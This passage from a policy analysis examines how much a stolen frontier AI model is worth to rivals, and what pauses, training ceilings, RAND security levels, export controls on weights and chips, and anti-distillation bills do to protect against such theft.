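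When only the leader stops, a copy still saves a follower seven months of work, but the thief's position relative to the leader improves. That matters a great deal to a state in a race and very little to a criminal group that wants to break into hospitals.

A short pause can make the next theft less valuable. If Anthropic's delay set American companies back six weeks without slowing Chinese developers, a seven-month lag would shrink to about five and a half months. The total gain from a copy depends on the square of the lag, so that gain would fall by about a third.

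Anthropic's answer is to use the pause to make theft harder. Amodei says the delay was primarily to give the company time to improve its alignment work and the security guarding the next model's weights. Daily Sabah reports that the company is setting up highly restricted computing clusters, which should also make its model designs harder to steal. This is a good answer if the security work succeeds before the more valuable model exists. Delaying pre-training helps because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Pausing only releases doesn't give this protection, because the finished model is already on the company's computers.

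A pause also leaves the leader's training capacity intact. A thief with a stolen copy would catch up, but the leader could resume training with far more chips than the thief, after spending the pause on experiments and safety research. The threat of a quick restart would limit how far ahead the thief could get. That threat would be weaker if the pause were a legal commitment that took months to reverse, or if the thief could use the copy to speed up its own research.

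For hacking, a pause would also help defenders, who could keep finding and fixing flaws while the frontier stood still.

### A common ceiling

Pachocki has proposed a different kind of limit, in which developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The level would be measured partly by how well the models predict text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman backed the idea and that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

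Unlike a speed limit, a ceiling would stop the leader while everyone below it could keep going at full speed. A follower seven months behind would reach the ceiling seven months after the leader, as in the bottom row of the table of slowdowns. After that, all the developers who respected the ceiling would be level, and a copy of the best model would give a follower nothing it had not already developed itself. A country that ignored the ceiling could pass it, and would do so up to seven months sooner with a copy.

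The leaders would also have to agree on how to measure the ceiling. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its models' loss per token look lower. A limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic at a lower level of ability than OpenAI.

### Whether progress is slowing down

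The latest evidence suggests that progress is speeding up, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study so far, drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and unreleased models and on interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

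The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out how the result varies with the method:

| Measure of growth since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
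| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these reports as very weak evidence.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons for caution from the study. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown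 Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap to go faster. Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could use its know-how without having its weights.

Public models alone give a less clear picture. Epoch AI's data show a steady rise since September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise didn't change speed. That argument is much harder to make when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, which Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

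Forecasts differ even more than measurements. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a more modest forecast that, if the trend in task length holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, looks at revenue instead. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt AI, so it measures model improvement only indirectly.

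Gundlach and colleagues expected that limits on data, computation and energy might soon slow the growth of training runs, and they cited a May 2025 projection that reasoning models would improve much more slowly. Evidence since then does not support an early slowdown. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

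Faster progress would have the opposite effect. If everyone sped up 1.9-fold, a copied model's seven-month advantage over the thief's own work would shrink to less than four months. If only the leader sped up, the advantage would still last seven months, but the copy would fall behind the frontier almost twice as fast.

Later thefts would be worth more, however, because the leader would be further ahead. If the leader progressed at 1.9 times the old speed for a year while a follower stayed at the old speed, the lag would grow from seven months to about 18. Someone who copied the best model then would gain more than six times as many point-years as someone who copied the best model today. METR's figure for all developers suggests that others are speeding up too, though by less than Anthropic, so the lag would probably grow less than this.

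## What laws and security rules protect

As the leading developers pull further ahead, a thief would gain more from stealing their best model, so it is worth spending more to prevent theft. Companies and governments can guard the weights, the research behind them, the chips, or the answers that models give to customers. Guarding weights is most useful if power lies in the finished model, while guarding research or chips is most useful if it lies in the capacity to train the next one. Nobody can be sure which view is right, so it matters how useful each measure would be if the other view were correct.

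### Security levels for weights

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, each matched to a class of attacker. RAND's 2026 framework for algorithmic insights uses the same five classes of attacker and adds its own measures.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the 2026 framework adds for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Software that watches important computers for intruders |
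| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal closed groups, screening of new staff, no personal devices |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the internet, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
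| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work, on-site living quarters, nobody in two of the top closed groups |

RAND says systems at the first four security levels can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed to stop, but says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

From level 2, a developer keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops. At level 3, it also lets staff and programs use the model through interfaces that resist copying. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the network, and Anthropic had such a limit by 2025, among more than 100 security controls. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to get out, which would give someone time to notice, but a page of research notes would take a few thousandths of a second.

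It is hard to say which level the leading developers have reached. Aschenbrenner reported in Situational Awareness that Google DeepMind, whose security he thought might be the best, rated itself at level 0 in 2024 on its own scale, where level 3 meant being able to stop a state like North Korea. That rating is more than two years old, and companies that use their own scales are hard to compare. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly publish all the details of their defences, but argues that policymakers still need a common measure of how secure developers are.

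Members of Congress have started asking AI companies how they protect their models. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), nine companies received letters in April asking how they handled insider threats and whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models. On 30 September, Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking them to describe their defences and provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights. None of the five companies had commented when Alper's story appeared.

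Khanna warned that stolen weights could end the American lead and let hostile non-state groups endanger all of humanity. The danger from such groups depends on what a model can do, so it remains after the model is no longer at the frontier. The warning about the American lead is exaggerated for today's models, because one stolen copy would put China only about seven months ahead of its own work. Khanna's questions also don't cover breaches like those of 2026, because a company could truthfully report no attempt to steal its weights while losing the research that produced them.

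### Security levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their insight levels on top of the weight levels, partly because both need the same basic protections, such as strong passwords and encryption, and partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. A developer could therefore sensibly choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, but the reverse would leave some insights exposed to anyone who stole the weights.

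Protecting insights is therefore the safer choice if nobody knows where power lies, since a developer with level 4 protection for its insights should also have it for its weights. But it disrupts research more, because a company can lock up a weights file without much affecting the researchers working on a better model, while protecting their insights means restricting how they work.

The main method is to divide research into compartments, groups whose members know only their own part. At level 2, teams informally keep sensitive work to themselves. At level 3, the developer names the groups and lists the members of each. At level 4, encryption separates them, so even a spy on the staff could reach only one set of insights. By level 4, the developer also reviews employees' social media posts and asks them to report certain relationships.

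AI agents make compartments harder to maintain. RAND warns that an internal coding assistant with access to most of a company's code could show employees material they aren't allowed to see. RAND's security level 4 also rules out assistants that run on outside computers. A frontier developer can run its own assistants, but each compartment would need a separate one with no information about the others' work, and the developer would lose some of the speed that agents bring.

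The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about costly physical protections, such as rooms that block radio signals and sound. Most of those from the intelligence services thought these protections essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. RAND takes no position on which insights deserve such protection.

### Export controls on weights

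In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which mainly limited where American companies could sell advanced chips. It also created the first export controls on weights. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵, a little over a third of that threshold.

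The rule exempted published weights, since a government cannot recall them. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to obtain a model worse than one they could download. Free models limit the value of stealing weights for the same reason. As open-weight models improved, the rule would have stopped covering older closed models, so it treated weights as losing value over time.

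The controls never took effect, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The controls would have done little to prevent theft, since thieves would not have applied for licences. They would mainly have stopped American companies from storing valuable weights in poorly guarded data centres abroad.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a broader order, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person its Fable or Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls it unprecedented for the government to control access to models as well as the models themselves. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that the company responded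 by switching off both models for everyone. The department lifted the order at the end of the month, according to DW.

Such an order denies rivals the best model while it lasts, which matters if power lies in using that model. But if power lies in the capacity to make the next one, the order hurts the country that issues it. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest models, and its foreign researchers, who are part of its training capacity, lost access to tools they used.

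### Export controls on chips

The usefulness of chip controls depends less on which view is right, because the same chips train models and run them. The controls directly limit the capacity to train models, and they also limit how much work a thief can get out of copied weights. They do very little against someone who needs only a rack or two. They also take effect slowly. A thief could run a newly copied model on chips already in the country, but a country that cannot add to its chips falls further behind each year as others buy more.

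American policy has moved back and forth. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip in return for a 25% fee. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill:

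- the AI Overwatch Act
- the Chip Security Act
- the Match Act

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, said together they would keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and tag exported chips so officials could locate them. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the change to a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips.

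The limit on chipmaking equipment may matter most in the long run, because without it China could eventually make its own substitutes for the chips it cannot buy. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, still expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

Because tighter chip controls also give a country more reason to steal weights, they make security at the American companies more important.

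### Bills against distillation

Two bills from 2026 address distillation, but neither had become law by mid-November. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges Congress to pass H.R. 8283, which she calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. She also wants the government to put the Chinese developers involved on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed organisations without a licence.

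The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House introduced on 22 October, is much milder. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* explains that the government's standards agency, NIST, would work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have 180 days to begin talking to companies and up to a year to publish the standards once they were written, but no deadline for writing them. A new model has typically taken the lead about every seven weeks, so several generations could pass before the standards appeared. The bill went to the House science committee and will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress meets in January.

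*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one sponsor called staying ahead "incredibly expensive" and said distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The other sponsor, George Whitesides, said that every month of preventing theft is a month gained for building safeguards. His modest claim fits the evidence on how much distillation adds. If Chinese developers can replace the answers they lose, a ban would gain months at most.

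The House Homeland Security Committee also wants to penalize illicit extraction. But it found in its November report that American firms are helping to supply training data for Chinese models. A law against distillation would not necessarily stop those sales.

### When to pay for security

Security takes years to build, but a model loses its lead in weeks, so a developer that waits until it has a model worth stealing will be too late. Starting early means spending money and researchers' time guarding models that few would gain much by copying.

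In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive in 2027 or 2028 and that developers had to start securing weights at once. If the work takes three years, a company that began in June 2024 would finish in mid-2027, before AGI arrived or just as it did. A company that began in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2029, one and a half to two and a half years after AGI.

He also expected security to slow research somewhat, but thought that keeping an advantage while working at 90% of full speed was clearly better than having everything stolen. The earlier illustration, in which the frontier rises about 14 points a year, allows a rough check. A leader working 10% more slowly would be 1.4 points behind its full-speed level after one year and 2.8 after two. The table compares that loss with what a thief would gain over the same two years, since both reduce the leader's advantage.

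| Over two years | Change in the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Security slows the leader by 10% | 2.8 point-years lost |
| A rival seven months behind copies one model | 2.4 point-years lost |
| A rival seven months behind copies every new leading model | About 16 point-years lost |
| A rival 18 months behind copies one model | About 16 point-years lost |

At the present lag, security that slows research by 10% hurts the leader slightly more than a single theft would. It is worthwhile only if the thief would steal repeatedly or the leader is much further ahead. This comparison leaves out misuse of the stolen model and any help it gives the thief's research, so it understates the case for security as models become better at research.

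Banerjee considers misuse and early access to unreleased models more important motives than selling access. That reasoning similarly suggests that a company should spend the most on protecting the models it keeps for its own use, including in the months before release, and much less on a model that will soon be ordinary.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that developers should guard their algorithmic secrets first, because companies were already working out the methods for AGI years before anyone could train it. He thought this was feasible, since perhaps only dozens of people at each company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

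The argument for protecting insights first is strong when competitors would take years to find them, but weaker when they would rediscover them within months, as happened with reasoning models. A company that starts with insights also cannot put off protecting weights for long, because RAND's security levels for insights include the weight protections. The main advantage of starting with insights is that they exist before the model does. A company that has not begun training has no weights to protect, but its researchers may already have settled on the design.

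Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks take the longest to arrange, in some cases years. A company can start paying for these early without slowing its researchers down, then bring in the strictest rules on travel, remote work and sharing when it has something that justifies them. Aschenbrenner warned against leaving all the restrictions until then, because imposing them all at once would disrupt research far more than introducing them in stages.

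A company that tightens security before its rivals may lose out. If security made one developer 10% slower, a model that took ten weeks to prepare would take about 11, and a rival might release a better one first. Aschenbrenner therefore thought the country would benefit if every developer accepted the delay, although each would rather avoid it. He also doubted that companies alone could stop China from taking the weights. One expert told him that even after a crash security programme, China could probably take them if it made that its top priority, and that reducing the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project.
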